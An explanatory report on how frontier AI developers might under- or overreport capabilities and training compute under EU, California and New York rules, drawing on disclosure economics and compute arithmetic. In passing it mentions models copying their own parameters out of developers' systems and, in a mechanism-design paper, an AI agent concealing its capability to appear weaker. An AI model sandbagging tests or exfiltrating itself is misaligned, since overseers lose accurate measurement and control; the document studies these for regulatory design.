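# Why AI developers might misreport their capabilities, and what makes their reports credible

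## What developers must report and how a report can mislead

Several governments now require the companies that build the most capable AI models to report on them. Depending on the jurisdiction, a developer may have to disclose how much computation it used to train a model, what the model can do, how the company manages the risks, and what has gone wrong. A set of such duties is called a reporting regime, whether the information goes to an authority or to the public. The European Union has one, and California, New York and Illinois have passed their own.

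These regimes rely on firms that know far more than the authorities do. The developer keeps the computing logs, runs most of the tests and chooses which version of a model outsiders can try. Underreporting means stating less capability, computation or risk than the developer knows or could readily find out, and it can help a firm avoid legal duties or hide progress from rivals. Overreporting means stating more capability or progress than the evidence supports, which can attract investment or deter competitors. How often developers do either is unknown. There is a good deal of evidence from older industries about what makes firms report honestly, especially on car emissions and company accounts.

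### What goes into a report

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need more than 300 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, but ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about twelve days. Training compute suits lawmakers as a trigger because a developer has to reserve the machines in advance, and so knows roughly how much compute a model will use before training ends. The European Commission makes this point in its published answers to questions about the EU's AI Act. It also estimates that a typical model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) takes about 10^23 FLOP to train.

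Compute is only a proxy for capability, which is what authorities care about. Developers test capability directly by running capability evaluations, in which they give a model software to break into, laboratory procedures to correct or long programming jobs to finish, and score the results. The score depends partly on elicitation, the effort put into getting the model's best performance, for example through tools, prompting, extra training or more running time.

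A safety framework is a developer's written commitment, made in advance, on which dangerous capabilities it will look for, what results would worry it and what it would then do. It also covers who is responsible for the risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles that a framework must assign under the EU's voluntary code: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

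In the EU, incident reports cover events that a model has directly or indirectly led to, such as deaths, serious damage to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's parameters and cases where a model copies its own parameters out of the developer's systems.

### Why a capability is hard to measure

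A report of an AI system's capabilities is harder to check than a report of gas emissions or sales. Two inspectors with decent instruments will get nearly the same figure for the mass of a gas. If a company books a sale, an investigator can ask the customer whether they paid and check the bank's record of the payment. Fraud still happens in both fields, but investigators know what the true number would look like. Capabilities have no agreed unit, and there is no customer or bank with a separate record to check.

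Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. A model may fail because the testers prompted it badly, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon, even though it is able to do the task. Passing does show that it can do the task, unless the answers had leaked into its training data. A test result is therefore closer to a lower bound on the model's ability than to a measurement of it, and the developer decides how much effort to put into getting a higher result.

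Suppose a model completes a difficult hacking task on one attempt in ten, and that each attempt is independent. A tester who allows a single attempt will report a success rate of 10 per cent. A tester who allows twenty, and counts the task as done if any of them works, will report 88 per cent (1 − 0.9^20). Both figures are correct for the same model. Which one matters depends on how many attempts a real attacker could make, which testing the model cannot determine.

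A report can also mislead if it covers only the public version of a model. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often keep "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, and that they may connect internal models to private code and let them launch training runs. An authority may learn little about these internal models from results for the public version, which refuses some requests and has restricted access.

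### The duties and who owes them

The EU has the lowest compute threshold. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's online text of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute is presumed to be a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", meaning roughly that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models and could do harm on the scale of the whole EU market. *Article 52* requires the developer (the "provider" in the Act) to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of it becoming known that it will.

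A provider can contest the label by arguing in its notice that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and it generally cannot rely on its own safeguards, because in the European Commission's view safeguards can make a systemic risk acceptable, but a model with an acceptable systemic risk still belongs in the category. If the argument fails, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

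Once a model falls into the category, *Article 55* (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) requires its provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Most of these providers have signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document drafted by independent experts, to show compliance. Signatories write a safety framework and, when they put a model on the market, a detailed report on that model.

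California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. Its compute threshold is ten times the EU's, and it reserves the heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, followed in December 2025 and is due to take effect, as amended, on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework in its SB 315. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) traces both later laws to California's example. The table compares the EU's two tiers of duties with the duties in California and New York. The reporting intervals for the two states come from Kwon and Casper.

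| Law | Who must report | What they report | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | Providers of models that, as a rule of thumb, exceed 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, images or video | Technical documentation; summary of training content | AI Office (documentation); the public (summary) | Documentation on request; summary on release |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP or designated by the Commission | Notice of the model; serious incidents; evidence of testing and risk management | European Commission, through its AI Office | Notice within two weeks; incidents without undue delay; evidence on request or under the code |
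| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; starred duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Safety framework*; transparency report; critical safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use* | The public (framework, transparency report); Office of Emergency Services (the rest) | Framework reviewed yearly; transparency report with each new model; incidents within 15 days; summaries quarterly |
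| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers, which must register | Safety framework; safety incidents; summaries of risk from internal use | The public (framework); the state (the rest) | Framework reviewed yearly; incidents within 72 hours; summaries quarterly |

The two state laws explicitly cover models that a company uses only internally. The EU AI Act covers such models less directly. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market at least when that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights in the EU. Models used only for scientific research fall outside the Act. Kwon and Casper note that the general framework is the main document for a purely internal model under the EU code, since the detailed model report is due only at market release.

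Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in either state law as of January 2026. Companies send confidential summaries of risk but keep the underlying test data. They contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies file trial protocols and results before a drug reaches the market. Ziosi describes California's approach more favourably, as one that trusts companies to design their own safety practices while empowering public bodies to verify the claims. The two accounts are compatible, because a state can have the authority to check a claim long before it has the staff, data and outside testers to do so. The Carnegie report itself lists a stronger evaluation ecosystem among the things California still needs.

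### Enforcement so far

European duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, when its AI Office gained formal powers. The Office can now demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, require a provider to reduce a risk, have a model restricted or withdrawn, and impose fines. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, "technical compliance dialogues" with companies remain the first choice, and the formal powers are for cases where these are not enough.

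The office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Press and legal accounts differ on the date and the number of recipients, but reading them together resolves most of the disagreement. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the requests to Monday 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That Wednesday, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, had confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. The 1 September date comes from later coverage, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which reported dozens of companies.

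Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* gives the figure "over 30" for the requests as a whole. Euractiv applies that figure only to the copyright questions and gives none for the developers of the most advanced models, who had to answer questions about safety and security. Mätzler describes general questions to providers and additional ones for those whose models carry systemic risk. Most likely, somewhat more than 30 companies received requests, and a smaller group of them had to answer the additional questions. Virkkunen did not disclose that group's size or members.

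Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission's safety questions covered how laboratories stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission sent the requests a few weeks after several publicised security incidents at large AI laboratories, including one involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them for months, so receiving one does not imply wrongdoing. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

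A model above 10^25 FLOP falls under the systemic-risk rules without any decision by the European Commission, which can bring other models under the rules by designating them. Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current. The Commission's main public guidance for providers contains no such list and names no designated model. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as "currently under review", so it may change.

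Compliance deadlines and a shortage of staff limit what the office can do for now. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a bulletin from the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls the unit that oversees systemic-risk models small and cites a recommendation from the organisation Pour Demain that the EU employ at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. California is at an earlier stage. In November 2026, Ziosi still treated three questions as open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incoming incident reports.

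### Six ways to mislead

A low test score can mean that the model is weak, that the test was weak or that somebody changed the number. An official cannot tell which from the score alone, although the law treats the three cases very differently.

The most obvious way a report can mislead is by stating something false, as when a developer's logs show 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP but it tells the AI Office 8 × 10^24. That is unlawful, and *Article 91* in the European Commission's text requires every formal request to mention the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. California's SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. A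 case under SB 53 would therefore depend on what the company had grounds to believe as well as on what was true.

Leaving out information is unlawful only where there is a duty to disclose it. The EU, for example, requires developers to publish summaries of their training content. Euractiv reported that many developers had published summaries with little detail or had published none, and some of the August requests went to companies that had not published one. A missing summary does not prove a breach, because the model may be old enough that its developer has until August 2027 to publish. A company can also lawfully send California a summary of internal risk without the test data behind it, which leaves out most of what an expert would want to see.

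With selective measurement, every number in the report is true. The developer in the hacking example runs one attempt per task, reports 10 per cent and never tries twenty attempts. Whether this breaks the law is often unclear. EU providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them with state-of-the-art tools, so a deliberately weak test could breach that duty, and a firm that knew the higher figure and hid it could be giving a misleading answer. But an authority would have to show that better testing was standard practice at the time. Investigators would also find less evidence against a developer that never ran the better test, because it would have less to hide.

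Companies can also interpret an unclear rule in the way that suits them. The European Commission currently treats every version that a provider derives from the same large pre-training run (the long first stage of training) as one model, whatever its name. A company could therefore launch a product under a new name in late 2026 and treat it as a version of a pre-August 2025 model, which need not comply until 2027. This is lawful under the Commission's reading, but outsiders may lack the technical details to check the company's claim. Other terms leave more room for dispute. Kwon and Casper note that neither state law defines "extensively", a word that helps determine when the laws cover internal use. They also note that the EU code lets providers judge whether a change to a model is "material" enough to require a new assessment. A convenient interpretation can turn out to be wrong even if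 nobody lied. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Threshold avoidance means changing an activity, or the way it is counted, to stay below the level at which a duty begins. Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A firm that plans its work to stop at 30 per cent, and reports that figure, has reported accurately and broken no rule. If it uses 40 per cent but reports 30, it has made a false statement. Staying under 10^25 FLOP is also lawful, but it doesn't fully protect a developer, because the Commission can still designate the model.

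Developers can also exaggerate their capabilities. A start-up seeking funding might announce that its model matches the best in the world when its own tests show that it does not. Overstating capabilities in response to a formal EU request would be as incorrect as understating them, but most exaggeration appears in sales material and investor presentations, which fall mainly under consumer and securities law. Misleading investors or customers about a firm's use of AI, or about what its AI can do, is called AI washing. It can be unlawful if the claim is false and matters to the people who rely on it. Optimistic claims about next year's model are much harder to challenge because there are no test results yet to check them against.

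## When a false report pays

Economists usually model a false report as a gamble. A developer that lies may launch earlier, spend less on safety or attract less attention from officials. If officials discover the lie, the developer pays a fine and loses some trust among its customers, staff and regulators.

### The honesty condition

Let G stand for the gain from the lie, L for the total loss if the authority sanctions the developer (the fine plus the damage to its reputation), and p for the chance that this happens. A developer that lies can expect G − p × L on average. If an honest developer neither gains nor loses anything, honesty is the better choice when

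p × L > G.

Statutory fines are part of L. They are multiplied by the chance of detection, so even a very large fine has little effect if authorities rarely catch anyone.

This version lets the liar keep its gain even after the authority catches it. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a study of trading agents built on language models, assumes instead that a detected liar loses the gain as well. Honesty then requires only p × L > (1 − p) × G, leaving aside the cost of preparing the reports, which the paper also counts. The right version for an AI developer depends on what the developer stands to gain, because an authority can take back profits but can't undo a six-month lead over rivals.

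Authorities also punish honest firms by mistake, and the difficulty of testing AI makes such mistakes likely. Suppose the developer in the earlier hacking example reports its 10 per cent in good faith, and the authority, which allows more attempts, gets 88 per cent and concludes that the developer hid the capability. Let p_lie be the chance of a sanction after a lie and p_honest the chance of one after an honest report. An honest developer now expects to lose p_honest × L, so honesty is the better choice when

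(p_lie − p_honest) × L > G.

How well a fine deters lying depends on how much more likely officials are to sanction a dishonest developer than an honest one. If they sanction both equally often, no fine is large enough to deter lying.

The table works this through with invented numbers. Lying gains the developer 100 million dollars, and a sanction costs it 500 million.

| Situation | Chance of sanction after a lie | Chance of sanction after an honest report | Average result of lying ($ million) | Average result of honesty ($ million) | Better choice |
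|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 30% | 0% | −50 | 0 | Honesty |
| Some mistakes | 30% | 15% | −50 | −75 | Lying |
| More inspections, same tests | 50% | 35% | −150 | −175 | Lying |
| Better tests | 40% | 5% | −100 | −25 | Honesty |

If the authority sometimes makes mistakes, a developer that lies expects to lose 50 million dollars, but an honest one expects to lose more. More inspections with the same unreliable tests raise the probability of a fine by 20 percentage points for both. Lying is still the better choice financially, and each honest developer expects to lose another 100 million dollars. Better tests make honesty the better choice again without a larger fine.

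The authority could raise the fine instead. With the error rates in the second row, L would have to exceed about 667 million dollars (100 ÷ 0.15), and an honest developer would then expect to lose 100 million to mistakes alone. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma*, a forum post, uses the same algebra to show that the fine has a ceiling. If wrongful sanctions and compliance together cost more than taking part is worth, honest developers will stay out of the regime where they can. A gentler option is to take back the gain. If a detected liar also lost its 100 million, lying would bring −80 million on average and honesty −75 million, so honesty would be slightly better.

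Some published formulas ignore mistakes in the checks. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) derives the smallest penalty that stops an operator from insuring one AI model and running another, assuming the checks never flag an honest operator. That may be nearly true for checks of a model's identity, but it is a poor assumption about capability, because two competent testers can get very different scores. The paper does require the penalty to deter every false report a firm might file. This matters because a developer that used 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP escapes the EU threshold by reporting either 0.99 × 10^25 or half the true figure, and the smaller lie is much harder to detect.

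### Why silence should not help

A developer that doesn't want to risk a lie could say nothing, but according to a well-known argument in economics, silence gains it nothing. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, developed the argument, and economists call the process it describes unravelling.

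Suppose three developers sell AI systems to hospitals, and each knows how safe its own system is. A fully informed hospital would pay 90 for firm A's system, 60 for firm B's and 30 for firm C's. Each firm can prove its quality at no cost. If all three stay silent, hospitals can't tell them apart and pay the average, 60. Firm A can get 90 by proving its quality, so it does. Hospitals then know that a silent firm must be B or C, so they offer 45. That is less than B's system is worth, so B proves its quality too. That leaves only C, which gets 30 whether or not it proves its quality.

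The argument works even with a single seller. In Grossman's example, a box that can hold 100 apples is labelled as containing at least six. Buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Milgrom applies the same reasoning to a firm trying to influence its regulator. The firm can withhold any piece of its data but can't misreport it. If the regulator can tell that something is missing, its best strategy is to assume that the missing data are very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The firm then does best to disclose everything.

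Under Grossman's assumptions, a law that compels disclosure adds nothing to a law against fraud, because firms volunteer the truth. But as Dye (2017) notes in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, antifraud rules must be strong enough to confine sellers to truthful statements. Unravelling therefore depends on the honesty condition. If firm C could safely claim a quality of 90, hospitals would have no reason to believe firm A when it made the same claim.

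### Where unravelling stops

In practice, markets often unravel only partway. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026) gives the example of nutrition labels. Makers of healthier food tended to label it voluntarily, while makers of less healthy food often did not. Compulsory labels then changed what people bought. The paper warns that developers can be just as selective in their voluntary "model cards", the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits.

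A firm may stay silent because rivals could learn from its disclosure. The resulting loss is called a proprietary cost. Suppose that proving quality costs each firm in the hospital example 20. Firm A still discloses, because it keeps 70, compared with 45 if it stayed silent. Firm B would keep only 40, so it stays silent with Firm C. If the cost is 50, A stays silent too. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed more generally in 1983 that the higher the fixed cost of disclosure, the better a firm's news must be before it will disclose (summarised in Richardson, 2001, *Discretionary Disclosure*).

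Disclosure can harm AI developers by helping their competitors. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that details of how a company divides its compute could alert competitors to a new training run well before the model's release. Most of this harm comes from publication, so a confidential report to an authority should reduce it a good deal.

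A firm may also be silent because it has nothing to report. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold facts that would be of no use to competitors. One reason is that outsiders may not know whether a manager has the information. Suppose disclosure is free again, but each of the three firms has only a 50 per cent chance of having tested its system. An untested firm's system is worth 60 on average. If only C hides its result, a silent firm is three times as likely to be untested as to be C with a bad result. Hospitals therefore pay (3 × 60 + 30) ÷ 4 = 52.5 for a silent firm's system. A and B still disclose if they have tested, but C gets 52.5 by staying silent, instead of the 30 it would get under full unravelling.

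This doubt is reasonable about AI. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that unexpected capabilities are often discovered only after developers have built and released a system. A company that reports no dangerous capability may therefore be hiding one, may have looked and found nothing, or may not have looked hard.

The most serious obstacle is that some claims about capability can't be proved. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) assumes that an AI agent can conceal a capability but can't fake one. The assumption also fits a developer's report on its model. A company can prove that its model can break into a server by having it do so, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that the model is unable to, because a test score is only a lower bound on ability.

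Unravelling should therefore work better for claims to investors than for claims to safety regulators. A developer can prove to investors that its model is powerful by demonstrating what it can do. A regulator wants to know that the model can't do something dangerous, and a developer with a harmless model has no proof that distinguishes that model from a dangerous one. Records of how hard its staff tried to draw out the capability would help, but they wouldn't be conclusive. A regulator that responded with extreme scepticism would treat harmless models as dangerous and raise the rate of wrongful sanctions in the honesty condition.

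All three obstacles therefore apply to capabilities. Training compute is much closer to what the theory requires, because the developer can use its logs to prove how much it used, although publishing the figure may still help rivals.

### What a duty to disclose changes

Reporting regimes replace voluntary disclosure with legal duties, but firms can still choose not to comply. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms weigh the cost of complying against the penalty for a breach. A harsher penalty for silence should then produce more disclosure, but it can also affect how much firms find out in the first place.

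*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2018) models a firm that first decides whether to investigate its product's quality and then whether to reveal what it found. Stricter enforcement makes the firm less likely to report selectively but also less likely to investigate, so the best fine may be lower than the maximum available. This result is awkward for AI because much of what authorities want to know exists only if the developer pays for the tests. A separate duty to run good tests, such as the EU's, addresses this directly if officials can recognise a good test.

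Penalties for withholding can even reduce disclosure. In Dye's 2017 model, a seller owes damages to buyers if they later discover that it withheld an estimate of an asset's value. Higher damages, or a higher chance of discovery, lead the seller to disclose less often. A likely reason is that buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller has stayed silent. If so, the effect should be weaker for fines, which go to the state. *Corporate Non-Disclosure Disputes* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2024) responds with a model of disputes between shareholders and managers in which greater liability encourages disclosure. Theory alone doesn't settle whether liability increases or reduces disclosure, so the details of a penalty matter as much as its size.

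### Making providers bet on their own compliance

Regulators might avoid some of these problems by making providers stake money on their own compliance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that can't see inside a provider's models and must judge them from a limited sample of their behaviour. To enter the market, the provider pays a fee C and chooses a licence from a menu. The licence sets a maximum price for the provider's service, which depends on how the service performs in the sample and can't exceed R. The regulator wants every non-compliant provider to stay out because it expects to earn no more than C from any licence, and every compliant provider to expect more than C from at least one.

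In a simple case, the licence pays R if the service passes a test and nothing if it fails. If the fee is 15 and R is at its cap of 250, a non-compliant provider will not pay the fee when its chance of passing is 6 per cent or less (15 ÷ 250), and a compliant provider will pay it when its chance is higher than that. The provider knows more about its system than the regulator does, and its decision to pay reveals part of what it knows.

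Each service has a distribution of evidence, which is the probability of each possible test result. According to the main theorem, a menu that keeps out all non-compliant providers and attracts all compliant ones exists if and only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex. Convex means that any random mixture of non-compliant services also counts as non-compliant, and closed means that the set includes its boundary.

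Suppose two non-compliant models each have an expected payoff of at most C from every licence. If a service sends a share λ of its queries to one model and the rest to the other, its expected payoff is a weighted average of theirs, so it is also at most C. If the rule counts this mixture as compliant, no licence can attract it without also attracting at least one of the non-compliant models.

Ordinary checklists create this problem. A rule might require a service to refuse more than 40 per cent of dangerous requests in biology and more than 40 per cent in hacking. If one model refuses 90 per cent in biology and none in hacking, and another does the reverse, both fail. But a service that picks between them at random for each request refuses 45 per cent in both fields and passes. Singh and colleagues suggest that a regulator could prohibit all such mixtures, though this would turn away some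 compliant providers, or could replace the separate thresholds with a single one on a weighted average.

They also tested licences for two image classifiers on bird photographs, where 95 per cent of the waterbirds in the training data appeared against water. One classifier tended to rely on the background, which the rule prohibited, and the researchers had trained the second to resist this. With the fee at 15 and the cap at 250, the compliant classifier's licence grew to the cap after an initial 300 calibration samples. The first classifier never earned back its fee.

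The result depends on the strong assumptions that providers know whether they comply and respond to expected profit, and that the regulator can charge for entry and limit what providers earn. None of the reporting laws described above provides for such charges or limits. A price cap also does not constrain a model that a company uses only internally. Most important for capability reports, the framework assumes the evidence is a fair sample of how the service behaves, so it offers no protection against a developer that makes a model look weaker in tests than it is in use.

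Bergemann and colleagues do address hidden strength, but in an AI agent that pretends to be weak. The designer in their model asks about the agent's capability before deciding what to let it do. If more capable agents also have goals closer to the designer's, the designer can do as well as if it knew everything about them. Asking is useless if more capable agents have goals further from the designer's, and the best policy is then to give every agent the same permissions. The analogy with developers is loose, but it suggests that self-reports will be least useful where the companies with the strongest models have the most to gain from hiding them.

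### Does a written record keep developers honest?

Charnock and colleagues are more optimistic. They argue that developers have "only weak incentives to mislead in their reports", because California's SB 53 makes companies publish how they assess and reduce the risks of internal use. If a claim turns out to be false or incomplete, regulators and others can use the written record against the company. They add that developers benefit from spotting worrying uses before these lead to serious incidents or enforcement.

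In the honesty condition, a written record raises the chance of a sanction after a lie and perhaps the size of the loss. It has the most effect when a claim is specific and somebody outside the company has evidence about it. A developer that says it has reported every serious incident takes a real risk if customers, employees or a cloud provider also know about the incidents. The same is true of a promise to run a named test before every release. A company that expects to deal with the same regulators for many years has more to lose from being found out than a start-up that may not survive the next funding round.

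The prospect of a loss deters lying less when the loss would come later. In the first row of the table, a lie gains 100 million dollars and carries a 30 per cent chance of a 500 million loss. If the loss comes at once, the expected loss is 150 million, which is more than the gain. If it comes after five years and the company discounts future money at 15 per cent a year, the expected loss is worth only about 75 million today, so lying is profitable.

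Some false reports may never be discovered. Grossman's 1981 paper also covers products whose quality buyers can't check, such as the construction of a car. The seller can then offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of proof of quality, because breakdowns are easy to see and bad cars have more of them. A written safety claim could work like a warranty if AI harms were as easy to observe and trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to a source. These features also make it less likely that anyone will hold a company responsible for an old false report.

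A record can also give companies a reason not to look for problems. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance, describes how firms suppress the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. Its evidence comes from cyber insurance, and it predicts the same behaviour with AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists fear of enforcement among the barriers to telling governments about test results. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, or legal protection for those who report, to reveal risks early. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own internal practices too closely.

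The argument is therefore strongest for plain falsehoods about facts that others can check, and weak for capability results that depend on how hard the developer tried. SB 53 has a good-faith exception, so a company that ran a mediocre test and reasonably believed the result may have little to fear from its own record. A company that ran a better test and hid the score is at greater risk, but only if someone finds the score.

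Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can check them, and they call for stronger external oversight. They cite a 2026 assessment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For that work, four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) let METR use the strongest models they had in-house. With such access, an evaluator can expose a false report before the developer profits from it.

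## Staying below a compute threshold

A developer can prove its training compute from its logs, but the total depends on which operations count as training. For a model near the reporting threshold, that choice can decide whether the developer has to report at all.

### How to estimate training compute

Engineers usually estimate the training compute of a language model with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

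A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of six. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, and in many recent models they are a small share of the total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the EU threshold.

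Now suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 4 per cent below California's threshold of 10^26. The developer then uses 20 per cent more compute to train the model to follow instructions and reason through problems, which brings the total to 1.15 × 10^26, above the threshold.

A second method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of a single Nvidia A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the estimate also needs a utilisation rate. If 50,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations a second run for 67 days, they perform about 1.16 × 10^26 operations at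 40 per cent utilisation and 9.8 × 10^25 at 34 per cent. An outsider who knew the number of chips and the dates, but not the utilisation rate, couldn't tell whether the model was above or below a threshold of 10^26 operations.

### What counts as training

The main training run uses only part of the compute behind a model. The developer in the example may have used another model to write some of the training data, or abandoned an earlier attempt. It may also have used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". The table adds these items one at a time, with invented but plausible quantities. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, instead of the six needed for training, because the model generating the text isn't learning from it.

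| Item | Assumption | Operations (× 10^26) | Running total (× 10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 400 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Later training | 20 per cent of the main run | 0.19 | 1.15 |
| Generated data | 10 trillion tokens from a model with 400 billion active parameters | 0.08 | 1.23 |
| Discarded run | An earlier attempt that stopped a quarter of the way through | 0.24 | 1.47 |
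| Teacher model | 1.6 trillion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 3.84 | 5.31 |

Every total in the last column is a correct sum. The largest is more than five times the smallest, and the teacher accounts for most of the difference.

Under Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act, as quoted by Heim and Koessler, the compute count includes whatever a developer does before release to make the model more capable, such as pre-training (the main run), generating data and fine-tuning. This clearly covers the first three rows of the table. The recital doesn't mention discarded runs or the training of a teacher model, but its general wording leaves room to argue that both count.

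Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, providers may estimate training compute from the hardware or from the model's design, using any method whose result they judge accurate to within 30 per cent. If a provider estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the true figure could therefore be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, and the upper end of that range is above the EU threshold. The margin allows for honest uncertainty, but a provider that calculates 1.15 × 10^25 from its logs may not pick a lower number from within the range, because the estimate has to reflect its best judgement.

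California's SB 53 counts both integer and floating-point operations. Its definition includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. By this count the model in the example used 1.15 × 10^26 operations, so it is covered. The definition does not mention generated data, discarded runs or teacher models. It lists what the count must include but does not say that the list is complete, so a developer and the state could disagree in good faith about what else to count. If later training had used only 3 per cent as much compute as the main run, the total without those extra items would be 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and whether the model was covered would depend on whether the generated data counted.

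The two laws can also give opposite answers when another firm does the later work. Suppose the developer releases its model after the main run, and a second firm trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is about a fifth of the original compute, so under the Commission's one-third rule the second firm normally doesn't become a provider. SB 53 adds the original run to the modification, which brings the total to 1.16 × 10^26. On that wording the second firm has trained a frontier model, even though it used only a sixth of the compute. The California Legislature's earlier *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which the governor vetoed in 2024, treated modification separately. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted only if the fine-tuning met its own compute threshold and cost more than 10 million dollars.

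### Should later training count?

Heim and Koessler argue for counting only the main training run. They point out that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning at the time usually added about 1 per cent to it. The largest addition they knew of, apart from one small robotics model, was 14 per cent. Developers and their customers also fine-tune the same model many times, so measuring again after each round would be impractical.

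The practical point still holds for small changes by customers, but the numbers are out of date. According to the research group Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, generated data and training in reasoning, all of which can use a lot of compute. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can raise a model's capabilities as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute would. A rule that left out later training would therefore ignore a growing share of what makes a model capable, and it would give developers a reason to shift work to those later stages.

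*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the most detailed proposal for closing such gaps. Its seven principles apply to money as well as compute. Some close loopholes, while others create exemptions that developers could abuse if there were no safeguard.

| Principle | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Count everything the developer spends on the project | Stops a developer from leaving out teacher models, data preparation and rejected versions |
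| Exclude free, open resources that others made | Spares developers a count they often can't make; an exception for their own recent releases stops them from publishing a half-finished model and then leaving it out |
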